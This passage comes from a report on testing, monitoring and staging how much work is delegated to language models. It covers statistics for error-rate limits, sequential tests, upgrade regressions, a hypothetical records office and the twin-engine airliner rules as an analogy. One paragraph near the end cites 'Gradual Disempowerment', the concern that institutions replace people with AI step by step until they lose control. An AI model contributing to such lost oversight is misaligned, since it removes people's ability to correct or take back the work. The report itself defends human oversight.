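The example is probably more pessimistic than most real cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate rose fourfold as the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. The total number of missed targets still fell by 92%, because there were 50 times fewer targets. On average, the miss rate rose by about 28% each time the number of targets halved, and it would have had to double each time to cancel the benefit. If the checker misses more than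 half of the errors to begin with, halving the number of errors always reduces the number missed, because the miss rate can't go above 100%.

Results from experiments in which people search images may not apply to checking text. Someone checking a date or a citation has to look it up, while someone searching an image only has to notice the target. Caruso and colleagues also found that the effect was stronger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Most people who check documents get little such feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them.

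Human review can work very well when errors are common. *For the record*, a review of software that writes medical notes from speech, reports that human editing cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. This is little evidence of how well the same editors would do if only one note in a hundred contained an error. *For the record* also warns that omissions are especially hard to spot, because the editor must notice that something is missing.

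### Seeded errors

One remedy is to plant known errors among the real outputs. Many airports do this by adding false images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of real trials. Adding 50 trials with feedback and more frequent targets helped the students find more of the real targets without more false alarms. The extra trials worked equally well spread out or in one block.

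The benefit was mostly limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. An office that plants only wrong dates is unlikely to make its staff better at noticing a missing exception in a contract. Seeding may also be no better than simpler methods. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection compared with having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tested seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. Forcing people to respond more slowly did not help.

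Seeding is useful even if it does not make people more attentive, because it measures the detection rate. Suppose staff review 1,000 outputs that contain about 5 real errors, and a manager adds 20 more outputs, each with one planted error. If staff catch 14 of the 20 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 70%, although with so few planted errors the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The manager needs to keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before anyone uses the work. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones.

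Showing people their own misses may also help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden faults the programmers fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three, though practice could explain some of the gain. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced misses of rare targets. A bonus for catching errors would also narrow the gap between a worker's break-even rate and the employer's.

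### Aiming checks at doubtful outputs

Checking only the outputs most likely to be wrong saves money, and the checker finds errors in a larger share of the outputs they check. In the earlier example with 500 unusual cases, that share is 4.8% when only the unusual cases are checked, compared with 0.3% when everything is.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this approach. They accepted GPT-4o's answer when it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, and left the rest to people, who could see its estimates. Accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when people decided every case with the AI's help. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74.7%, when the researchers hid the estimates in the uncertain cases and slightly widened the range of automatic decisions. Most of the benefit came from deciding who should handle each case. The researchers had first adjusted GPT-4o's estimates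 to match how often it was right, and an institution would need to do the same with its own model.

Two models with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but only 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second system's doubtful outputs were easier to identify. At $2 a check, reviewing the first system's work would cost $1,920 more for every 10,000 outputs.

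Warnings can also direct attention. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the cases. Doctors who also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models, scored significantly higher than the rest. But the other models had no particular reason to share the planted errors, so the traffic light would probably catch fewer of the errors that ChatGPT makes on its own.

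How well people check an answer also depends on what supporting information they see. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against a full document, a few relevant passages from it, or another model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. They were faster with the passages than with the full document, and similarly accurate. The explanations also made them faster, but led them to trust wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) likewise found that people accepted more answers as correct when they saw a model's reasoning, although half of the answers were wrong. A checking tool should therefore show the relevant passage before any verdict from a model.

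The main weakness of targeted checks is that they miss errors the system makes confidently. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the use of AI to flag errors in US food-aid payments. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by also doing ordinary reviews of other cases. Even when the AI flagged every detectable error, only 21 met the target with flagged cases alone and 27 with both kinds of review, because the AI could not detect some kinds of error. An institution that targets its checks should therefore also review a random sample of the outputs that the system marks as safe.

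## Testing a model before giving it a task

To apply the break-even rule, an institution needs the model's error rate on the institution's work. A public benchmark can't provide this, partly because its mix of cases differs. Suppose a model gets 1% of routine cases and 10% of unusual ones wrong. Its error rate would be 5.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each, about 1.5% in an office where 5% of cases are unusual, and 6.4% in one where 60% are unusual. The prompt, documents, tools and standard for a correct answer will also differ between the benchmark and the office.

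A model's benchmark score may not even predict its accuracy on other questions of the same kind. The US standards agency NIST used results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks to estimate "generalized accuracy", meaning accuracy on the wider set of questions that a benchmark is supposed to represent. ExecutiveGov, a trade news site, reports that this can differ from accuracy on the benchmark's own questions and needs a separate calculation. NIST has also begun testing models on data they can't have seen in advance, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. That prevents memorised answers, but the test questions still don't come from the user's own task.

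### Designing the test

An institution can measure the rate itself in six steps.

1. Write down the exact model version, settings, prompt and tools, and define what counts as an error in an output.
2. Draw real cases at random from recent work. Cases that staff have already resolved are convenient, because the right answer is on file.
3. Sort the cases by stakes and difficulty, and sample each group separately.
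4. Before seeing any results, set the tolerated error rate for each group, the number of cases and the number of errors allowed.
5. Have people grade the answers without knowing who or what wrote them.
6. Approve the model for a group only if it meets the limit set for that group.

Separate samples matter because high-stakes cases are often rare. If they make up 5% of an office's cases, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of them. Even if the model gets all 15 right, its error rate on such cases could be as high as 18%. If the office instead tests 300 cases from each group, it must weight the results by each group's share of cases to get an overall error rate. If the model gets 1% of routine cases and 2% of high-stakes cases wrong, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 2%, or 1.05%, not the 1.5% average of the two samples.

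Mixing in answers written by staff makes the blind grading more convincing and measures the human error rate. A few planted errors will show roughly what share of mistakes the graders miss.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the model's true error rate is p and its errors are independent. The chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that is still plausible after a clean test is the one that makes this chance 5%:

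(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 1%, this gives 2.996 / 0.01005, or 298.1, so the test needs 299 cases. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and the formula simplifies to

p ≈ 3 / n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication in a sample of more than 30 patients.

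If the test finds one error, the calculation uses the chance of finding at most one:

(1 − p)^n + n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The table gives the number of cases needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is no higher than each limit. For a limit of 1%, the number rises from 299 to 473.

| Errors found | Limit of 1% | Limit of 0.5% | Limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |
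| 1 | 473 | 947 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 1,258 | 6,294 |

These figures assume that graders catch every error and that the cases are independent. If graders catch only 80% of errors, a test that finds no errors needs 373 cases instead of 299 to support the 1% limit. If the 299 cases come in sets of five near-copies, and the correlation between errors within a set is 0.5, they count as only about 100 independent cases, and the limit rises to about 3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) presents a cautious way to assess software when testers doubt that their cases are independent.

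A 1% limit is an upper bound on the model's error rate, not an estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using upper limits to be cautious can backfire in later decisions. If every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the expected error rate after 299 clean cases would be about 0.3%. Using 1% instead in the break-even rule would make each check look about three times as valuable.

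Demanding a perfect score also rejects many good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance of completing 299 cases without an error. The same model passes a 628-case test that allows two errors 97% of the time, while a model with a 1% error rate still passes only 5% of the time. Factories face the same choice when they inspect deliveries. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a textbook chapter on these inspections, gives the usual risks as 5% for rejecting an acceptable batch and 10% for accepting a bad one.

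### Stopping early when the evidence is clear

A sequential test updates the result after every case and stops once the evidence is strong enough, whereas a fixed test continues to the end even if the model fails badly at the start. The classic sequential test is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test. RAC, a reliability centre of the US Department of Defense, explains it for pass/fail data.

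The tester chooses an acceptable error rate p₀, an unacceptable rate p₁, the risk α of rejecting a model whose error rate is p₀, and the risk β of approving one whose error rate is p₁. A running score starts at zero. Each error adds ln(p₁ / p₀), and each correct output adds ln((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)), which is negative. The tester rejects the model when the score reaches ln((1 − β) / α) and approves it when the score falls to ln(β / (1 − α)).

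Suppose the acceptable error rate is 0.1%, the unacceptable rate is 1%, and the risks of failing an acceptable model and passing an unacceptable one are each set at 5%. Each error then adds 2.30 to a running score, and each correct output subtracts 0.00905. Testing stops when the score reaches +2.94, meaning the model fails, or −2.94, meaning it passes.

| Errors so far | Approve after this many cases | Reject if the latest error came by |
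|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | – |
| 1 | 581 | – |
| 2 | 837 | Case 185 |
| 3 | 1,092 | Case 440 |

If the model makes errors on cases 40 and 130, the test ends at case 130 with a rejection. If its only error is on case 40, the test ends with approval at case 581. On average, the test takes about 415 cases when the true rate is 0.1% and about 250 when it is 1%. A test of fixed length with the same limits on both risks needs 628. But a single run can take more than 628 cases, and a model whose true rate lies between 0.1% and 1% could get either result.

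Newer methods can also greatly reduce the testing needed. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, reduced it by 80% across 206 models by stopping once the margin of error on a score reached 2.5 points. That margin is far too wide for an institution trying to distinguish an error rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, but their method can also stop when a score is clearly above or below a chosen limit. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a method that remains valid whenever the tester stops, and reports that it needs 54% to 62% fewer cases than competing methods. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adds that stopping early requires the cases to come in random order and the model to stay the same throughout the test.

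### The cost of looking repeatedly

The sample sizes for a fixed test are valid only if the tester chooses one in advance. Suppose a tester plans 299 cases, extends the test to 473 after finding one error, and to 628 after finding two. A model with a 1% error rate would pass each stage alone no more than 5% of the time, but it would pass at least one of the three about 9% of the time. Starting again after each failure is worse, because the same model has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten separate 299-case tests.

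The same problem affects comparisons between two models. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) calculated how often researchers would find a "significant" difference between two equally good treatments if they tested at the 5% level each time they looked at the data.

| Number of looks | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
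| 100 | 37% |

A simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) gave almost the same figure, 37.6%, for 100 looks. With unlimited looks, a false finding is eventually certain.

Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance level at each look at the results, about 1.6% for five looks and 1.1% for ten. In one lymphoma trial with five looks, the final difference was significant at the ordinary 5% level but not at the stricter one, and Pocock called it interesting but inconclusive. An office that reviews a model's results every month should therefore set at the start how many of those reviews can lead to a decision.

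### Monitoring after approval

Approval applies to the model and the work as they were during the test, and either can change. To notice a rise in the error rate from p₀ to p₁, an institution needs to check a random sample of outputs. NIST's *Sample sizes required* gives the formula for the size of the sample:

n ≥ [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, counting only rises, and the 1.282 gives a 90% chance of noticing a real rise. For a doubling from 0.5% to 1%, the formula gives about 2,400 outputs, which would contain about 12 errors at the old rate and about 24 at the new one. This is slightly too few outputs, because errors come in whole numbers. An alarm set at 19 errors would go off by chance about 4% of the time and catch a doubling about 87% of the time. A correction in the same guide adds 200 outputs, which brings the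 chance of catching a doubling close to 90%.

The sample must be larger if checkers miss errors. If they catch 70% of errors, a rise in the true rate from 0.5% to 1% appears as a rise from 0.35% to 0.7%, which takes about 3,400 outputs to notice. A sudden failure that raises the rate from 0.5% to 5% takes only about 100.

An office that wants to check every day whether the error rate has risen can keep a running score like the one in the sequential test, but reset it to zero whenever it would go negative. To detect a doubling from 0.5% to 1%, each error adds 0.69 to the score and each correct output subtracts 0.005. The office investigates when the score reaches a set threshold. This will eventually happen even if the error rate never changes, so the office has to choose a threshold that makes false alarms tolerably rare.

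These sample sizes determine how quickly a model can earn trust in live work.

| Outputs checked per week | Clean run for a 1% limit | Clean run for a 0.1% limit | Noticing a rise from 0.5% to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 weeks | 5.8 years | 4.6 years |
| 100 | 3 weeks | 30 weeks | 24 weeks |
| 1,000 | Under 2 days | 3 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

An office with ten outputs a week would probably see several new releases before it could show an error rate below 0.1%. In four months it would check about 170 outputs, enough to show a rate below about 2% if none contained an error. The office could instead test the model on old cases, or pool results with other offices that use the same model and setup for the same task. But grading 2,995 old cases would take as much work as checking every output for nearly six years. For low-volume, high-stakes work, continuing to check every output usually makes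 more sense.

### Carrying evidence over to a new version

A new version of a model often resembles the old one, so ignoring the old version's record wastes evidence. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) consider how far a system's record can support claims about its successor's reliability. They point out that software brings new difficulties to such arguments, which engineers have long used for mechanical systems. Language models are a hard case because retraining can change their answers on subjects the developer never meant to affect.

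One compromise is to give old results less weight than new ones. *Generalized Power Priors for Improved Bayesian Inference with Historical Data* (2025) describes the standard method, the power prior, which raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. For counts of errors, this multiplies the old cases and old errors by that number, so old results are ignored at 0 and count as much as new ones at 1.

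Suppose the old version made no errors in 2,000 cases, and the new one has made none in 150. The table gives the upper 95% limit on the new version's error rate, again assuming every rate was equally likely before any tests.

| Weight on old results | Equivalent clean cases | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 350 | 0.85% |
| 0.5 | 1,150 | 0.26% |
| 1 | 2,150 | 0.14% |

The limit depends mostly on the weight, which is a judgement about how similar the versions are. *From priors to performance* (2026) reviews methods that use the data to adjust the weight, so that old results count for less when the new ones disagree with them. When errors are rare, these methods have little evidence to work with. A new version with a 1% error rate would have a 22% chance of making no errors in 150 cases, and its results would then look just like the old version's.

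An institution should therefore fix the weight before it tests the new version, and check whether a weight of zero would change its decision. A low weight such as 0.1 may be reasonable for a minor update. Zero is safer for a new generation of models, or when an error would have very serious consequences.

### Upgrades that add errors

A new model can be better on average and still get cases wrong that the old one got right, which researchers call "negative flips". *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts them in upgrades of small open models. The table shows four of its results.

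| Upgrade | Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | +14.2 points | 217 of 880 (25%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K, school mathematics | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (3%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH, harder mathematics | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55%) |

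The models got fewer than half of the MMLU-Pro questions right, so some of the old right answers were probably lucky guesses. They had 7 to 9 billion parameters and ran without a reasoning mode, so the rates shouldn't be applied to today's leading models. A model that errs on 1% of cases can be wrong on only about 1% of the cases its predecessor got right, but those may be the most important ones.

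Suppose an office handles 9,500 routine cases and 500 high-stakes cases a year.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in routine cases | 190 (2%) | 95 (1%) |
| Errors in high-stakes cases | 2 (0.4%) | 20 (4%) |
| All errors | 192 (1.9%) | 115 (1.2%) |
| Loss at $100 per routine error and $50,000 per high-stakes error | $119,000 | $1,009,500 |

The upgrade cuts the number of errors by 40% but raises the losses more than eightfold. A random test of 300 cases would probably not reveal the higher losses, because it would contain about 15 high-stakes cases and the new model would have a 54% chance of getting them all right.

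Changing something other than the main model can have the same effect. *RAGFlip* (2026) examines searches that get worse when a developer replaces only the tool that retrieves documents. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) deals with correct answers that a model loses when developers teach it to abstain. An institution should therefore retest a task after a new release and after any change to the search tool or to how readily the model declines to answer.

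Sheng and Lu also looked for signals that could identify negative flips without an answer key. The new model's own confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but no signal was best on every type of task. They then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model in three upgrades. Only one upgrade showed a clear gain, of 1.8 percentage points on a set of 164 programming problems, or about three problems.

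Keeping the old test cases and running both versions of the model on them is more reliable. Staff can then read every case that changed from right to wrong and see whether the new errors share a subject or a type of document. Cases that the old model got right are useful for finding new errors, but a test made up only of those cases is biased against the new model, and one made up only of the old model's failures is biased in the new model's favour. The decision to upgrade should be based on a fresh random sample from each group of cases, answered by both models.

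## When to widen, hold or withdraw delegation

An institution that has tested a model still has to decide how much the model may do before a person checks its work. It should set the rules before the results come in, because staff who have reorganised their work around a model have reasons to excuse its errors. The table shows one possible schedule with three delegation levels. Its figures are for the example that follows, and other institutions would need their own.

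| Level | What the model does | Tolerated error rate | Entry test | Minimum time before the next level | Step back after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Writes replies, which a person checks in full before sending | 5% | At most 2 errors in 124 cases | 3 months | Errors in 5% of a month's drafts |
| Targeted review | Sends most replies itself and passes doubtful ones to a person | 2% | At most 2 errors in 313 cases | 6 months | 8 errors in 400 sent replies |
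| Sampled review | Sends every reply, and staff check a random sample afterwards | 1% | At most 2 errors in 628 cases | – | 8 errors in 800 sent replies |

Each entry test is long enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below the tolerated rate. For targeted review, the test counts only replies that the model would have sent without review. Each group of cases must qualify separately, so a model may send routine replies while only drafting the difficult ones. The minimum periods are there because a test on old cases can miss problems that appear only in live use, such as a seasonal rush of unusual questions.

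To apply the triggers, staff check 100 sent replies a week under targeted review and 200 under sampled review, and add up the errors over four weeks. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% would make 8 or more errors in 400 replies in only about one four-week period in 1,000. A model with a true rate of 3% would do so in about nine periods in ten.

Some events call for less delegation whatever the measured error rate. A new model, prompt or tool is limited to drafting until it passes requalification. If even one error does serious and lasting harm, staff pause that kind of query until they know the cause. The task also returns to drafting if staff stop checking the sample, or if they find fewer than half of the errors that a manager plants in it, because nobody then knows the error rate.

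### A records office

A hypothetical county records office answers 1,000 emailed queries a week. About 950 are routine, such as what a birth certificate costs. The other 50 are high-stakes, such as whether a claim on a house is still registered. Checking a draft takes four minutes, costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. A wrong routine answer costs $100 in wasted trips and repeated work, and a wrong high-stakes answer costs $5,000.

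The break-even error rate is therefore 2.5% for routine queries and 0.05% for high-stakes ones. Showing that a model's error rate is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 cases without an error, or 2.3 years of high-stakes queries. The office decides to keep the model at drafting for high-stakes queries indefinitely.

In January the model makes one error in 124 old routine cases and starts drafting replies. Staff check every draft for three months, and the model marks 15% of them as doubtful. In April two graders recheck 313 drafts that the model would have sent without review. They find one error, so the office moves routine queries to targeted review. Staff now read about 142 doubtful drafts a week and a sample of 100 sent replies, and the weekly cost of checking falls from $1,900 to $484.

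In October the office considers moving to sampled review, the highest level of delegation, but decides against it because it would cost more overall. The larger sample would cost $400 a week, so the change would save only $84 a week in review costs. Checking the doubtful drafts prevents about $570 in losses a week, because 5% of them contain errors, twice the break-even rate.

### An upgrade that fails

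In November the developer gives 60 days' notice that it will retire the version the office uses. The replacement scores higher on public benchmarks, but the office tests it on 313 new routine queries that it would have answered without review and finds seven errors, above the limit of two. The old version makes one error on the same queries.

In five of the seven errors, the model gives an old certificate fee from its training data, although its documents include the current fee list. The new version also expresses doubt less often, and passes only 3% of queries to staff, down from 15%. The office keeps the old version running and rewrites the prompt to require that fees come from the list. The new version makes four errors in a second test on fresh queries, so the upgrade fails again.

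On day 60 the old version stops being available. The new version's four errors in 313 cases are few enough for drafting, so the office uses it only to draft, and staff check all 950 routine drafts each week. That takes 47 more hours a week than targeted review did, which is more than one full-time job. If the office had cut that job when the first model did well, it could not have gone back to checking every draft.

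The office then adds a rule that any reply mentioning a fee goes to a person. The model makes one error on a third set of queries. After a month of drafting, the office restores targeted review for replies that don't mention a fee. A month is enough because the staff and the queries haven't changed. The office would not have allowed a fourth attempt, because each new test gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck.

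### Twin-engine airliners

Aviation regulators have used a similar schedule for decades. From 1953 a US rule kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, measured at one-engine speed. As engines became more reliable, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended the limit in steps. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) lists extensions to 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988.

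Each step has its own limit on how often engines shut down in flight. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, an appendix to its design rules, gives the entry rates below, and its guidance for airlines, *Extended Operations (ETOPS and Polar Operations)* (2008), gives the rates that trigger an investigation. All rates are in shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours.

| Distance from an airport | Rate needed for approval | Airline's earlier experience | Rate that triggers an investigation |
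|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12 months with the aircraft | 0.05 |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 12 months at 120 minutes | 0.03 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 | Approval for 180 minutes | 0.02 |

At the longer distances, the rate that triggers an investigation is higher than the rate needed for approval, so an aircraft that barely qualified doesn't trigger one after a single bad month. The records office's schedule has a similar gap between two errors in 313 cases, or 0.6%, and its 2% trigger.

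The FAA considers the causes of engine shutdowns as well as their rate. It normally wants 250,000 engine-hours of experience before approval. At a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, that would include only five shutdowns, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.006 to 0.047. The manufacturer therefore has to report the cause of every shutdown and, in most cases, show that it has fixed the problem. Similarly, an office that finds seven errors in a test can learn more by reading them than by calculating the error rate to another decimal place.

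Small airlines have the same statistical problem as small offices. An airline with two twin-engine aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, logs 16,000 engine-hours, so a single shutdown puts its rate at about 0.06 per 1,000 engine-hours. The FAA acknowledges this and doesn't withdraw an airline's approval solely because of a high rate. The airline has 30 days to report what it has found, and the FAA may shorten its permitted distance from an airport if the airline's maintenance or operations are at fault. The records office can reduce delegation first and investigate afterwards, because checking more emails is much less of a burden than rerouting aircraft.

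The stepwise approach worked well. According to the FAA, these flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004, and the shutdown rate fell to less than half its 1980s level.

The comparison with AI has limits, though. A pilot knows at once that an engine has stopped, but a false statement may go unnoticed. After a shutdown, the aircraft flies to an airport on its other engine, while a false reply may do harm as soon as someone acts on it. The second engine is useful because it rarely fails at the same time as the first, and the FAA helps keep it that way by telling airlines to avoid doing the same maintenance on both engines during one visit. Two language models often make the same errors, so a second model is a weaker backup than a second engine.

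Engines also stay in service long enough for a worldwide fleet to build a record, and airlines must report shutdowns to the FAA within 96 hours. An institution using a language model usually has only its own results, and the developer may replace the model within about a year.

### What a forecast may decide

A forecast is good enough for decisions that will do little harm if it turns out wrong. If the records office expects a much better model next year, it can collect test cases now, train staff to grade them and negotiate a longer notice period before the vendor retires a version. If the better model never arrives, the office has lost some staff time but still has a useful test set. Cutting the jobs of the people who check replies is riskier, because the office may not be able to rehire them in time if the forecast is wrong.

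Whether a forecast can justify letting a model act untested depends on the cost of an error. Suppose the office thinks there is an 80% chance that a new version gets 0.5% of routine replies wrong and a 20% chance that it gets 5% wrong. The average is 1.4%, below the break-even rate of 2.5%, so letting the model send replies immediately would save the office an average of about 88 cents a reply. But that is only about $1,400 over the two weeks that a test takes. If the rate turned out to be 5%, the office would lose about $1,600 a week until it found the problem through the sample.

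For high-stakes queries, the forecast's average error rate would have to be below 0.05%. A 1% chance of a 5% error rate is enough to reach that limit, so the forecaster would have to be more than 99% sure that the new version's error rate was below 5%. Forecasts of error rates are far less reliable than that, as the backtest on OpenAI's models showed. A forecast can therefore justify giving permission before testing only when errors do little harm, are easy to correct and show up quickly. In those cases, a test usually takes so little time that skipping it gains little.

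The Boeing 777 may look like a counterexample. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (1994) allowed the 777 to qualify for 180 minutes before it had carried a single paying passenger. Two commenters objected. One of them proposed a limit of 120 minutes until the engines had logged 20,000 hours, or 50,000 if their technology was new. The FAA replied that five requirements together could replace that experience:

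- Boeing had to design the engine installation to prevent shutdowns, not only to survive them.
- It had to remove the causes of shutdowns and diversions on earlier aircraft.
- It had to run an engine through 3,000 simulated flights and a complete aircraft through 1,000.
- Failures in those tests had to be no more frequent or serious than on aircraft already approved for 180 minutes.
- It had to fix every safety problem that the tests revealed, and keep reporting problems once the aircraft was in service.

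The FAA chose 3,000 flights because 99% of the problems that caused shutdowns on earlier aircraft had appeared within that number. It therefore approved the 777 by replacing one kind of measurement with another, not by forecasting that engines would keep improving. The equivalent for a language model is a large test on old cases. This test can shorten the period of live drafting, but it can't be skipped. Language models have no equivalent of the 99% figure, because a new kind of question can expose a new error at any time.

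European regulators were less convinced and kept European airlines' 777s to 120 minutes for the first year, according to Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful*. Norris reports in Flightglobal that they wanted 50,000 engine-hours in service before allowing 180 minutes for the General Electric-powered version. Even with no shutdowns, 50,000 hours would have shown only that the shutdown rate was below about 0.06 per 1,000 engine-hours, three times the rate needed for 180 minutes. The delay was therefore more useful for revealing unexpected kinds of failure than for measuring the rate.

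The FAA allows one limited use of prediction. An aircraft with a shutdown rate between 0.02 and 0.05 can qualify for 120 minutes if the manufacturer lists fixes that should lower the rate to 0.02. The expected improvement isn't enough to qualify it for 180 minutes, which requires another year in service.

### Moving early or waiting

The best argument for moving early is that waiting also has drawbacks. Boeing made this argument for the 777. Norris quotes Ron Woodard, then president of its airliner business, as saying the company had done everything it needed to for 180 minutes. Collins made a similar argument about AI when he wrote that an employer should have left human recruiters out of a task the model did better alone. For the records office, three months of drafting instead of targeted review costs about $16,000, after allowing for the errors the extra checks catch. If the office also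 had a long backlog, people would wait weeks for answers the model could have given correctly in seconds.

Rapid improvement strengthens the case for widening delegation sooner, because a better model may be available by the time a cautious office has finished testing one. But an office uses a specific version, and a new version can be worse at the office's task even if models as a whole are improving.

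The main argument for waiting is that people lose the skills they would need to take a task back. Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that operators of automated plants get little practice at the work, yet have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the work is hardest. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found some evidence of this skill loss at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so something else may have caused part of the fall.

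In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear that institutions will replace people with AI step by step, each time for sensible reasons, until people have lost influence that they can't easily regain. The stakes are much lower for an office that uses a model to reply to email, but it can get stuck in the same way. Once it has lost its experienced staff and closed its old system, it has to keep using the model even if the error rate rises.

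Both arguments are strong, and they mostly concern different decisions. The drawbacks of delay are a reason to let the model send routine replies as soon as it passes the test. The risk of dependence is a reason to keep enough trained staff to operate at the next lower level of delegation. The records office could have staff answer 5% of routine queries without the model. At 20 minutes each, that would take 16 hours a week, and it would also show how often people get the same queries wrong.

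### When releases come faster than tests

Developers sometimes release new models within weeks of each other. Tech Jacks Solutions notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 13 days after Claude Opus 4.8. An office that adopted every release and spent three months drafting with each before moving to targeted review would never reach that stage.

But older versions usually remain available for much longer. An institution can pin a version by requesting it by its dated name, so that the developer doesn't switch the institution to a newer one. Google Cloud promises to keep Claude Opus 4.8 until at least May 28, 2027, a year after its release. OpenAI's August 7, 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on December 11, 2026, after 16 months, according to a list quoted in *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

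An undated name gives no such protection. OpenAI updated the model behind the name "chat-latest" on October 7, 2026, and recommends other models for business software. The forum thread began when a developer asked whether it was safe to replace a dated version with the undated name. The switch isn't safe for an institution that needs its test results to stay valid.

Pinning a model version only delays the problem, because the provider will eventually retire it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises customers at least 60 days' notice and advises them to test replacements well before a model retires. Anthropic gave 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 23, 2026 to January 22, 2027, while OpenAI gave about six months for one of its image models. Sixty days is shorter than the schedule's three months of drafting, so an institution that waits for the notice before it starts testing may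 have to narrow its delegation.

An institution can also test every release automatically by running a private set of old queries on the new model overnight and having staff review the answers that differ from the approved ones. This test can reject bad versions with little effort, but passing it shouldn't be enough for approval, because an office that tests every release will sooner or later pass a bad one. The queries also go out of date, and staff may gradually adjust the prompt to suit them.

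Skipping releases often costs less than it seems. A full test of 313 replies by two graders costs the records office about $1,250. If a new version lowers the error rate in sent replies from 0.3% to 0.2%, the office saves about $80 a week and recovers the cost of the test in about 15 weeks. Testing and adopting a new version every two months would therefore lose money.

The three methods work best together. The office can pin its approved version, run the automatic test on each new release, and fully requalify about once a year, or sooner if a release looks much better. It should start requalifying at least six months before the earliest date its version could retire, to leave time for a second attempt if the first test fails. This works for an office with hundreds of queries a week. For an office with ten a week, a single test could take almost half the life of a pinned version, so it should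 usually keep checking every reply.

### Existing rules

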